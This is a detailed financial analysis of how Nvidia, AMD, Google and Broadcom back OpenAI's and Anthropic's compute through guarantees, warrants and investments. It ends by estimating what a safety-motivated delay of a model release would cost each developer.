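Nvidia is right that its cash does not pay the rent as long as OpenAI does, but it doesn't address where OpenAI gets the money. OpenAI expects to pay from growing revenue and further fundraising, The Next Web reports, and Nvidia has been one of its investors. Even if OpenAI never misses a payment, the deal is circular because SB Energy would not have signed the lease without Nvidia's credit and the campus will use Nvidia's chips.

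### Does it inflate demand?

Critics say that Nvidia is creating artificial demand for its own products. Other companies might see chip orders for the Ohio campus, expect a larger market and build too much, even though OpenAI could not have rented the campus without Nvidia's support.

Nvidia's filing partly supports the critics. The company wrote that AI model makers and neoclouds cannot secure long-term infrastructure contracts and investment-grade financing. It also estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. That is probably OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Some sales to large cloud companies therefore depend on OpenAI as well.

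According to Fortune (2026), Kress told investors in August that she expected AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, and that other customers could use the same equipment if a lab changed its plans. She described the risk on Nvidia's investments in its partners as "limited". Nvidia does not need to guarantee leases for the top five hyperscalers, whose combined capital spending it put at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

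Estrada (2026) called those quarterly results the toughest rebuttal yet to people who believe AI is a bubble. Revenue had more than doubled in a year to $96.2 billion, and about half of the data center business came from customers other than hyperscalers. The growth is good evidence of strong demand, but the customer mix is less convincing because the non-hyperscaler half includes neoclouds that Nvidia supports.

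Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on the share of its sales that its investments funded. Its revenue was $177.8 billion in the six months to July 2026. If the companies it invested in had immediately spent the whole $42.4 billion on its chips, the investments would have paid for 24 percent of sales. The true share must be much lower, since companies spend such money over several years and on many other things. Nvidia also lets some customers with investment-grade ratings pay between 90 days and a year after delivery, which makes buying easier but doesn't change who ultimately pays.

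Nvidia also could not meet demand for its chips in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI had ordered fewer, other customers would probably have bought many of the chips it left. In that case, Nvidia's support mostly affects who gets the chips and does little to raise total sales.

The critics have a stronger case about the years after 2028, when the Ohio campus is due to open and chips may no longer be scarce. Nvidia is already ordering for that period. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. If customers who depend on its support cannot pay, Nvidia could have to honor its guarantees and be left with parts it can't use.

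### Nvidia's commitments by November 2026

Nvidia's support for its customers goes well beyond OpenAI. These are the main items in its August filing:

| Type of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies | $99 billion | Already invested, at current value |
| Promised share purchases | $25 billion | When agreed conditions are met |
| Unsold neocloud capacity | $36 billion | If other customers do not rent it |
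| Leases it plans to pass to others | $20 billion | If it has not passed them on when they begin |
| Guarantee for the Ohio campus | $105 billion at most | If OpenAI defaults and the landlord loses money |
| Guarantees for neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion at most | If a neocloud defaults |

These promises add up to about $190 billion, not counting the shares Nvidia already owns. Nvidia will probably pay much less, because most of the total becomes due only if something goes wrong. The $99 billion of shares includes large gains in value and equals almost a third of Nvidia's total assets.

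The $36 billion for neoclouds follows a model that Nvidia introduced in the spring, similar to its earlier promise to CoreWeave. A neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent the capacity, typically for six years. The neocloud can take back the capacity at any time and sell it to someone else at a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the equipment, and in some cases Nvidia receives a share of the revenue. This protects a neocloud and its lenders if demand is weak and lets them keep most of the benefit if it is strong.

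Guarantees have grown fastest. The State of AI puts the first one, from late 2025, at up to $860 million.

| Date | Nvidia's maximum liability under guarantees |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $0.86 billion |
| January 2026 | $3.5 billion |
| August 2026 | $108.5 billion |
| November 2026 | $118 billion |

When Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion on November 17, it had made no payments on its guarantees. This is encouraging for the older neocloud guarantees, but investors can't learn much from it about OpenAI, because the first Ohio lease does not begin until 2028.

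## AMD's offer of its own shares to OpenAI

In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI, which planned to buy 6 gigawatts of its AI chips, a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. The month before, AMD's larger rival Nvidia had offered to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. AMD could hardly have matched that in cash, since analysts expected its revenue for all of 2025 to be about $32.8 billion, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

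### What OpenAI must do to get the shares

OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). To collect all 160 million shares, it must buy the other five as well, and several other conditions must hold:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Purchases | The first shares vest after AMD delivers 1 gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the last after purchases reach 6 gigawatts |
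| Share price | AMD's shares must reach set targets, which rise to $600 for the last batch |
| Share performance | AMD's shares must also pass performance thresholds, which AMD has not described |
| Technical and commercial milestones | OpenAI must meet these before it can take each batch |
| Time | OpenAI must meet all the conditions for a batch by October 5, 2030 |
| Supply agreement | OpenAI loses any shares it has not yet earned if AMD ends the agreement for cause, for example over a serious breach |

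The contract, AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025), is public, but AMD withheld the size of each batch, the lower price targets and the details of the technical and commercial milestones. In its announcement, AMD linked those milestones to what OpenAI needs to achieve to use the chips at scale.

Chip purchases by approved third parties count as well as OpenAI's own. A neocloud could therefore borrow money to buy AMD chips and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still get the shares.

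### What the warrant is worth

Because OpenAI pays only a cent per share, the warrant is worth almost as much as the shares:

value = 160 million × (share price − $0.01)

The cost of the chips is less certain. VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of an AMD earnings call puts AMD's possible revenue from the OpenAI deal at well over $100 billion over the next few years. Spread over the deal's 6 gigawatts, $100 billion is about $17 billion per gigawatt, less than half of the $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia estimates for its own equipment. At the bottom of Nvidia's range, 6 gigawatts would cost $210 billion. AMD may charge less than Nvidia, or its revenue estimate may not cover all 6 gigawatts.

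| AMD share price | Value of all 160 million shares | Share of a $100 billion chip bill | Share of a $210 billion chip bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $165 (before the announcement) | $26.4 billion | 26% | 13% |
| $214 (at the close that day) | $34.2 billion | 34% | 16% |
| $454 (late November 2026) | $72.6 billion | 73% | 35% |
| $600 (the highest target) | $96.0 billion | 96% | 46% |

At $600 a share, OpenAI's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, which would cover almost the whole cost of its chips on the lower estimate and a little under half on the higher one. Selling that many shares would probably push the price down, so OpenAI would raise less in practice.

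Scott's *AMD Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (2026) values the warrant at $72.6 billion, assuming that OpenAI has earned every share. AMD's price would have to rise another 32 percent from $454 to meet the last target, so the warrant was worth less than $72.6 billion in November.

AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the offer because their share of the company shrinks. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in January 2026 (AMD, 2026). Issuing another 160 million to OpenAI would give it 8.9 percent of the enlarged company.

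The other shareholders could still do very well. If AMD's price rose from $165 to $600, their shares would gain about $709 billion in value, while OpenAI would receive stock worth $96 billion. The announcement alone raised the price from about $165 to $214 in a day, according to TechCrunch's *Wall Street analysts explain how AMD's own stock will pay*. That added about $80 billion to the value of the other shareholders' stock, more than twice the value of the whole warrant at the new price.

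### A discount in AMD's accounts

When a company gives a customer shares to win its business, US accounting rules generally treat the shares as a discount, which reduces the company's revenue. Suppose AMD sells OpenAI $10 billion of chips, and the part of the warrant tied to those chips was worth $1 billion when AMD issued it. AMD would collect $10 billion in cash but report $9 billion of revenue. The two companies also agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes.

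The discount generally depends on the warrant's value on the day AMD granted it, not on what the shares are worth later. At $165 a share, the total discount could not have been more than about $26 billion, and it should have been well below that because OpenAI might never earn some of the shares. AMD could therefore report a fairly modest discount and still give OpenAI shares worth $96 billion.

Later changes in the warrants' value can appear elsewhere in the accounts. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that customer warrants led to large noncash changes in AMD's profit under standard accounting rules in the third quarter of 2026. AMD seems to revalue at least some warrants as its share price moves. If it records them as a liability, a rising share price increases that liability and reduces AMD's profit.

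The changes did not affect AMD's free cash flow or its adjusted profit, which excludes items the company considers unrepresentative. AMD has a reasonable case for leaving the changes out, because a jump in its share price is weak evidence of how many chips it sold. But adjusted profit then excludes a cost to shareholders.

### Shares instead of cash

AMD gives OpenAI a stake in AMD, which OpenAI earns by buying AMD's chips, and pays no cash. If OpenAI stops buying, AMD loses a customer but keeps the shares that OpenAI has not earned. Nvidia, by contrast, paid cash for OpenAI shares, so it loses money if OpenAI fails.

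OpenAI can use the AMD shares to help pay for chips. After it earns a batch of shares, it can sell them on the stock market and spend the money on the next gigawatt. The investors who buy the shares supply the cash, which AMD then receives as revenue. The arrangement is circular, much as if AMD had sold new shares itself and given OpenAI a rebate.

For example, if there were six equal batches, each would contain about 26.7 million shares, worth $12.1 billion at $454 a share. That would cover almost three quarters of OpenAI's next gigawatt if it cost $17 billion, or about a third if it cost $35 billion.

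The warrant can't help pay for the first gigawatt, because OpenAI gets no shares until AMD has delivered it. At the time of the deal, RTÉ reported that it was unclear how OpenAI would pay. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI had brought in about $4.3 billion of revenue and used up $2.5 billion of cash.

OpenAI also can't easily raise money on shares it has yet to earn, because it needs AMD's permission, with narrow exceptions, to transfer the warrant outside its group of companies. Once it has the shares, it can sell most of them freely, though it must notify AMD before some large private sales and can't knowingly sell to companies on a confidential list. An agreement that runs until October 2033 commits AMD to help register the shares for public sale.

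### A reward with an expiry date

OpenAI owes AMD no penalty under the warrant if it buys its second gigawatt of AMD chips six months late, and it may simply get the shares six months later. By contrast, if a developer misses an interest payment, its lenders can usually declare a default and demand early repayment. OpenAI has promised to buy the first gigawatt, however, so backing out of that purchase could be a breach of contract, and AMD might then be able to cancel the rest of the warrant.

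On October 5, 2030, OpenAI loses every share that it has not earned or is not yet allowed to take, so a long delay could cause it to lose more shares. The table shows how fast it would have to buy the other five gigawatts, depending on when it completes the first.

| First gigawatt complete | Months left | Time for each further gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 45 | 9 months |
| Middle of 2027 | 39 | 7.8 months |
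| End of 2027 | 33 | 6.6 months |
| End of 2028 | 21 | 4.2 months |

OpenAI could lose the last batch of shares if it paused for six months in 2030. That batch would be worth $16 billion if the six batches were equal and AMD's share price were $600. A six-month pause in 2027 would cost OpenAI little if it could catch up later. The confidential schedule could contain earlier deadlines, but AMD mentions none in its public description.

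As with Nvidia's original offer, the schedule depends on hardware, not model releases. OpenAI could hold back a dangerous model and still earn its AMD shares, if it could afford the next gigawatt without that model's revenue.

OpenAI's decisions could also move AMD's share price. AMD's shares rose about 30 percent on the day of the announcement, so news that OpenAI was cutting its orders could make them fall sharply. OpenAI might then miss a price target, and any AMD shares it already held would lose value.

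For the same reason, the warrant would be a poor source of cash in a downturn. If demand for AI fell, OpenAI would need money most when AMD's shares were cheap and the price targets were out of reach. Shares that OpenAI had earned during a boom and kept would be more useful, because it could sell them to pay rent during a delay. But it may have to sell them long before then to pay for chips.

### The first gigawatt

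The original plan was to begin deploying the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD sells the chips in large server racks called Helios. In July, its new servers were in full production and due to ship within months, according to *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November that the company had started shipping the MI455X, a chip in the MI450 series, in volume during the third quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle had all brought their first Helios racks online.

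OpenAI had almost certainly not received a full gigawatt by the end of September. AMD's data center business brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter from all its customers, including sales of ordinary server processors. Even on the lower estimate, a gigawatt costs about twice that. AMD expected fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion from all its products, according to 东方财富网, so the first batch of shares will probably not vest before 2027.

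If OpenAI completes the first gigawatt in the middle of 2027, it will then need to buy about 1.5 gigawatts a year to finish by October 2030. On AMD's November call, an analyst put the company's planned 2027 deployments for all customers at roughly 3 gigawatts. At that rate of deployment, OpenAI would need about half of AMD's output. The analyst asked whether customers would have enough money and land. Su answered that AMD was planning the sites with them and knew which data centers the chips were going to.

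OpenAI is also introducing its own custom AI chips, which could compete with AMD's for the same money and space. AMD would still benefit a little, because OpenAI chose AMD processors to run alongside the first of these chips.

Part of OpenAI's AMD capacity will come from TensorWave, a neocloud that specializes in AMD chips. On November 16, TensorWave announced that it would supply 457 megawatts for six years, about 8 percent of the 6-gigawatt plan (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) notes that TensorWave had only 35 megawatts installed at the time and expected to deliver the first new capacity in 2027. The companies have not announced whether this capacity counts toward the warrant.

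### Meta, Anthropic and AMD's other customers

In February 2026 AMD gave Meta a warrant nearly identical to OpenAI's. It covers another 160 million shares, requires purchases equivalent to 6 gigawatts and has price targets of up to $600, according to AMD. Meta also has to meet technical and commercial conditions. Meta's first shares vest when AMD ships the first gigawatt, while OpenAI's vest after delivery.

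AMD offered Meta warrants on much the same terms as OpenAI, although Meta is profitable and can pay for chips from its advertising income. AMD therefore uses warrants to win large orders away from Nvidia as well as to help customers that are short of cash.

If both customers earn all their shares, AMD will have issued 320 million new shares, about 16 percent of the enlarged company. At $600 each, they would be worth $192 billion. AMD's other shareholders might accept that dilution in return for 12 gigawatts of sales, but a third warrant on the same terms would reduce their stake to below 80 percent.

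With Anthropic, AMD agreed to invest cash in its customer, as Nvidia does. In July 2026 it committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic, which plans to use 2 gigawatts of AMD chips (Constantin, 2026, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic and deploying 2 gigawatts*). The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027.

AMD has also begun to guarantee its partners' rent on data center leases lasting up to 15 years. At the end of June 2026, it could have owed up to $4.1 billion under these guarantees, far less than Nvidia's $118 billion. Unlike in the OpenAI deal, the partner can give AMD warrants to buy the partner's shares in return for the guarantee.

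## Anthropic's data centers, financed on other companies' credit

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supports slowing AI development if necessary, as long as its rivals slow down too. It has also signed some of the largest computing contracts in the industry, and it cannot cancel most of them. Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Google and AMD all supply Anthropic and have invested in it or promised to. Google and the chip company Broadcom have also guaranteed some of the payments for its data centers and chips.

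### Investments paired with purchases

In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In return, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, which supplies chips to Azure, agreed to invest up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

The two investments could cover half of the $30 billion purchase. If Azure's costs are similar to Oracle's and Nvidia supplies all the equipment, Nvidia would earn about $13 billion to $15 billion in gross profit from the purchase, more than it promised to invest.

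The deal is circular, but Anthropic no longer depends on it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in May 2026. The most that Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest is about 12 percent of that. An ING strategist quoted in DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) thinks such deals make strategic sense for both sides and are not "financial engineering". Anthropic is a good example, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, slightly more than the two investments combined.

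Amazon made a larger deal of the same kind in April 2026. It agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Amazon paid $5 billion up front, and the rest depends on milestones.

Amazon has also offered Anthropic credit. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, identifies a credit facility in Amazon's accounts. The facility becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing, and expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, so the facility should last until May 2029. The targets concern hardware rather than model releases, as did the stages of Nvidia's original offer to OpenAI.

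### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. Tully counts $630 billion in seven computing and equipment contracts. Of that, $441 billion (70 percent) is non-cancellable and take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses what it contracted for.

Other totals differ because they cover different contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts cloud purchases alone at $475 billion or more, and the total with chip leases at up to $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a total of roughly $800 billion. The $441 billion matters most for Anthropic's financial flexibility because Anthropic could not reduce it by cutting back.

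Anthropic's large contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing at the Colossus data centers, under an agreement that runs through May 2029. The total could reach $45 billion, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's firm obligation at any time is therefore about $3.75 billion. SpaceX might end the agreement if xAI needed the chips for its own models.

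About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business, Kahn reports. Anthropic's own non-cancellable commitments are about 40 times that. It has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, and such contracts would narrow the gap.

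Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, far more than the $482 million it spent on property and equipment. Tully expects that spending to grow because Anthropic has started to buy some of its own chips. The November listing raised about $81 billion. Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders who sold stock, so Anthropic probably has somewhat less than $200 billion, which is under half of its non-cancellable commitments. However, the payments are spread over many years, and its customers will cover at least part of them.

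### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

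Investors therefore had notice that Anthropic's directors could legally give up revenue for safety. But Anthropic's legal form does not excuse it from any contract. The directors could delay a model for a year over shareholders' objections, and Anthropic would still owe Amazon and Microsoft the agreed payments.

Anthropic also told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments, though it expects its growth rate to decline over time.

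Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to play down the danger of AI and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He also notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its AI research.

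Lawyers write prospectuses to sell shares and to protect the company from lawsuits, so the tone is weak evidence of how the directors would act if they found a dangerous flaw. The commitment figures are much more reliable, since Anthropic could face penalties for misstating them.

### Broadcom's guarantee for the chips

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance one Anthropic project. Of that, $34.5 billion is for chips and about $15.2 billion is for five data centers. The chips' share, about 70 percent of the total, is close to the BIS economists' rule of thumb.

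A special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors led by Apollo, buys Google-designed chips called tensor processing units (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If the lease payments repay the whole debt in that time, they will average about $7 billion a year before interest.

The SPV's debt has three parts:

| Part | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
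| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Suppose the SPV still owes $20 billion on the two guaranteed parts, and the chips sell for $12 billion. Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion, and the B investors would get nothing from the sale. Broadcom's liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion.

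The A2 investors accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B investors, a saving of $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the A2 investors are also repaid before the B investors.

Forkast reports preliminary plans for a second chip lease of the same type, worth $36 billion, which would bring the total to about $71 billion.

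### Google's guarantees for the buildings

Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the five data centers, which have a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, and supplies that capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

TeraWulf, a former bitcoin mining business, is the developer of one of them, Lake Mariner in New York State. Google backs $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent there and received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*. TeraWulf was worth about $5.84 billion in early November 2026, so a 14 percent stake would have been worth about $820 million. Google's share is probably smaller now because TeraWulf has issued new stock.

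If Fluidstack defaults at Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. Suppose Fluidstack stops paying after four years, with six years left on the lease and $2.5 billion of debt outstanding. Rent averages $670 million a year, so taking over the lease would cost Google about $4 billion over those six years. A termination payment might cost at most $2.5 billion, but only the first option would let Google use the building. Google would probably take over the lease if computing was still scarce.

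Google's guarantee covers Fluidstack's failure to pay, not Anthropic's. If Anthropic paid Fluidstack three months late and Fluidstack covered the rent from its own cash, Google would not have to pay.

In Kentucky, by contrast, Anthropic rents directly from TeraWulf. In July 2026 it signed 20-year leases on a campus that TeraWulf is building at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville. TeraWulf said at the time that a party with an investment-grade credit profile backed the agreement, according to Techzine's *TeraWulf signs AI mega-deal with Anthropic*. On November 4, TeraWulf announced that Google would support the project's borrowing.

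| | Lake Mariner | Hawesville, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Computing capacity | 378 megawatts | 401 megawatts |
| First lease term | 10 years | 20 years |
| Rent over that term | $6.7 billion | About $19 billion |
| Project debt | $3.2 billion at 7.75% | About $5 billion planned |
| What Google receives | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf | A fee from Anthropic and TeraWulf |
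| When Google's support starts | When each lease begins | When the last data hall is running |

According to *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), Google's support in Kentucky ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade rating for three months. TeraWulf expects that to happen in 2028, when the last data halls are also due, so Google's guarantee might last only a few months if everything goes to plan. It could last many years if the rating agencies are slow to give Anthropic that rating.

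TeraWulf will hand over the halls in stages from late 2027. Anthropic will start paying rent on the first of them before Google's support begins, so lenders will not have that support for the earliest rent payments. Google also has not guaranteed to lenders that the buildings will be finished.

*Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agreement also limits when Google can exit a lease. For the first six years of coverage, Google cannot leave while its TPUs in the building can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. If all 401 megawatts are reserved for that equipment, Google would have to stay as long as its TPUs could draw about 200.

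Brinsa sees the guarantee as a way for Google to secure rights to the capacity. The six-year condition fits that view, since Google would have good reason to hold on to a building full of its own chips. It is less clear here than at Lake Mariner that Google could take over the lease outright.

### Lenders want more in autumn 2026

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to hold back the growth of AI computing in the near term. Its best evidence is that lenders committed much of the money in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was far smaller than it is now. Two later deals suggest that lenders have become more demanding.

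Volta, a months-old start-up, is due to supply Anthropic with computing capacity from a 133-megawatt site in Norway under a six-year contract worth about $10 billion. It began marketing $5 billion of debt for the project in October. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) describes the high interest rates and a credit-rating provision as signs of nervous lenders. Such provisions usually tie the interest rate, or the collateral lenders can demand, to a company's credit rating. A one-percentage-point increase in the interest rate on $5 billion would cost $50 million a year.

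The Volta deal also relies on J.P. Morgan's credit. The bank provided a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, a promise to pay if a company fails to meet its obligations. Forkast describes it as moving risk from the start-up to established institutions. It equals about nine months of contract payments, so it could cover a temporary interruption in payments but not the loss of the customer.

TeraWulf is preparing to sell about $5 billion of junk bonds for the Kentucky campus and to add $1 billion of its own money. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $45 million, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). At 8 percent interest, the bonds would cost $400 million a year, more than twice TeraWulf's annualized revenue. Anthropic's rent, which averages $950 million a year, could cover the interest, but none of it arrives before late 2027.

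Google's backing attracted buyers easily in October 2025. Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of Lake Mariner bonds, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). A year later, TeraWulf's shares fell 6.6 percent on the day it announced the Kentucky guarantee, but the guarantee was probably not the cause. Two rivals fell further that day, Cipher Digital by 18 percent and IREN by 9 percent, as Moadel (2026) reports in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*.

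The Kentucky bonds had no price or rating in early December, but TeraWulf's chief financial officer said early feedback from investors was positive. Blackstone, an investment firm that also lent money for Anthropic's TPUs, has warned investors that Anthropic may not get an investment-grade rating right after its listing. If it doesn't, Google's guarantee would last longer, which would help the bondholders but cost Anthropic and TeraWulf more in fees.

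### More time, or a say for Google

Guarantees can give a developer time to get through financial trouble. Because Google and Broadcom reassured the lenders, Anthropic got chips and buildings without paying for them upfront and could keep its cash for a bad year. If Anthropic missed rent, Google might cover it for a while rather than lose a customer for its chips. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose money if Anthropic failed.

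Like Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI, these guarantees do not reduce the rent during a delay. A year's rent in Kentucky equals about five days of Anthropic's sales, at the rate of the $16.8 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic could not pay that rent, it would already be in serious trouble with Amazon, Microsoft and its other large suppliers.

Brinsa argues the opposite, that credit guarantees "start to look like ownership" when AI revenue comes late. If Anthropic withheld a dangerous model in 2029, lost many of its customers and could no longer pay for its data centers, Google could take over the Lake Mariner lease and train its own Gemini models there. Anthropic's caution would then have given a competitor more computing power and might not have slowed AI development much.

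A default on both the chips and the buildings would be more complicated. Broadcom could take over the chip lease while Google took over the building that houses the chips, and the two would have to agree on what to do with them. They might well prefer to give Anthropic easier terms, perhaps in return for a larger order or a longer commitment to TPUs.

Before a default, Google has much less influence. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so Google probably cannot vote on who runs the company, let alone on whether to release a model. Anthropic also has enough cash that a default on its rent looks unlikely for now. Brinsa's warning would apply much better to a developer that had run out of cash and needed help from its guarantors.

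The rating condition in Kentucky could matter sooner. Anthropic can end Google's guarantee and the fee by earning a strong investment-grade rating. Rating agencies look for steady revenue, so a long delay to an important model could postpone the rating and keep Anthropic dependent on Google's credit longer.

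## What a delayed model release would cost in each case

A frontier developer that delays a model loses some sales but still owes nearly everything it has promised to pay for computing. The six cases differ in who must pay and how easily the payer can get out of the commitment.

| Case | Who owes whom | For how long | Does payment depend on use? | Who pays if the first party cannot | What the payer can postpone or cancel |
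|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | Meta owes rent to its venture with Blue Owl's funds | 4 years from 2029, renewable up to 20 | No | Nobody else | Meta can leave after 4 years, but owes any shortfall in the site's value |
| CoreWeave's chip loans | CoreWeave's subsidiaries owe lenders | About 5 years on the newest loan | No | CoreWeave, for most of the loans | Only what the lenders agree to |
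| Oracle | OpenAI owes Oracle, which owes its landlords | About 5 years for OpenAI, 15 to 19 for Oracle | Unpublished for OpenAI, no for Oracle | Oracle must still pay the landlords | Oracle can delay buying equipment; OpenAI's rights are unpublished |
| Ohio campus | OpenAI owes SB Energy | Up to 20 years, from 2028 | No | Nvidia, up to $105 billion, if the landlord loses money | Unpublished; changes need Nvidia's consent |
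| AMD's chips | OpenAI owes AMD for the first gigawatt | Until October 2030 to earn all the shares | No, OpenAI buys the chips | Nobody else | The other 5 gigawatts, at the cost of unearned shares |
| Anthropic | Anthropic owes cloud companies and the owners of chips and buildings | 5 years for chips, 10 for Amazon's cloud, 20 for the Kentucky site | No, for $441 billion of contracts | Broadcom and Google, within limits, for some chips and buildings | The SpaceX rental, on 90 days' notice, and parts of some others |

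None of the published terms includes a discount for idle chips. Most of these commitments run for at least four years, far longer than a safety delay of three or six months.

A late model costs Oracle and CoreWeave nothing directly, because they sell computing. They would suffer only if a customer stopped paying or asked to pay less. In November 2026 Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed to carry out its OpenAI contract, after raising another $20 billion from debt and shares. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the total includes vendor financing. Oracle is now less likely to run out of money during construction, but it still needs OpenAI to pay for the finished sites.

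Conditional support, such as AMD's warrant and Amazon's later investments in Anthropic, is easier for a developer to manage during a short delay than rent or debt. During a long delay, the support may stop, because it depends on the developer continuing to take new computing capacity.

Meta can pay its rent from advertising, and xAI has financial backing from SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on selling access to their own models, so a delayed release reduces the income that pays for their computing.

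### Three kinds of caution

A developer that delays a new model can keep selling its older ones, but it loses the revenue the new model would have added and perhaps some customers to rivals. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) attributes to new models, price changes and business demand. If the new models had caused the whole increase, delaying them would have cost about $3.3 billion a quarter. The true figure is probably lower, unless a delay would also have driven away many existing customers.

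Customers don't seem to leave all at once when a developer falls behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models lost ground to rivals in practical quality over the summer, yet the company's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic was still releasing models then, so this is only weak evidence of what would happen if it stopped.

A developer that loses sales also needs a little less computing. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. A developer that rents chips by the hour would therefore lose about 85 cents for each dollar of lost sales. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would lose the whole dollar unless it found another use for the chips.

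A developer can also limit a model to approved customers, which should cost less than withholding it completely because those customers still pay. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses. If a new model would add $1 billion in revenue a quarter, split the same way, selling it only to businesses would cost OpenAI about $500 million a quarter. Selling it only to a vetted group that makes up a fifth of demand would cost $800 million a quarter, plus the expense of vetting.

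Stopping training doesn't reduce sales until the next model is late, since the existing models are unaffected. But training and research use far more computing than serving customers does. Kahn puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (about $1.6 billion a month), four times what it spent on serving customers.

A single training run is a much smaller part of the cost. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimates that a run for a leading model costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, roughly the cost of one month of Anthropic's research computing. Matsuoka expects a run to cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, which would make abandoning one far more expensive.

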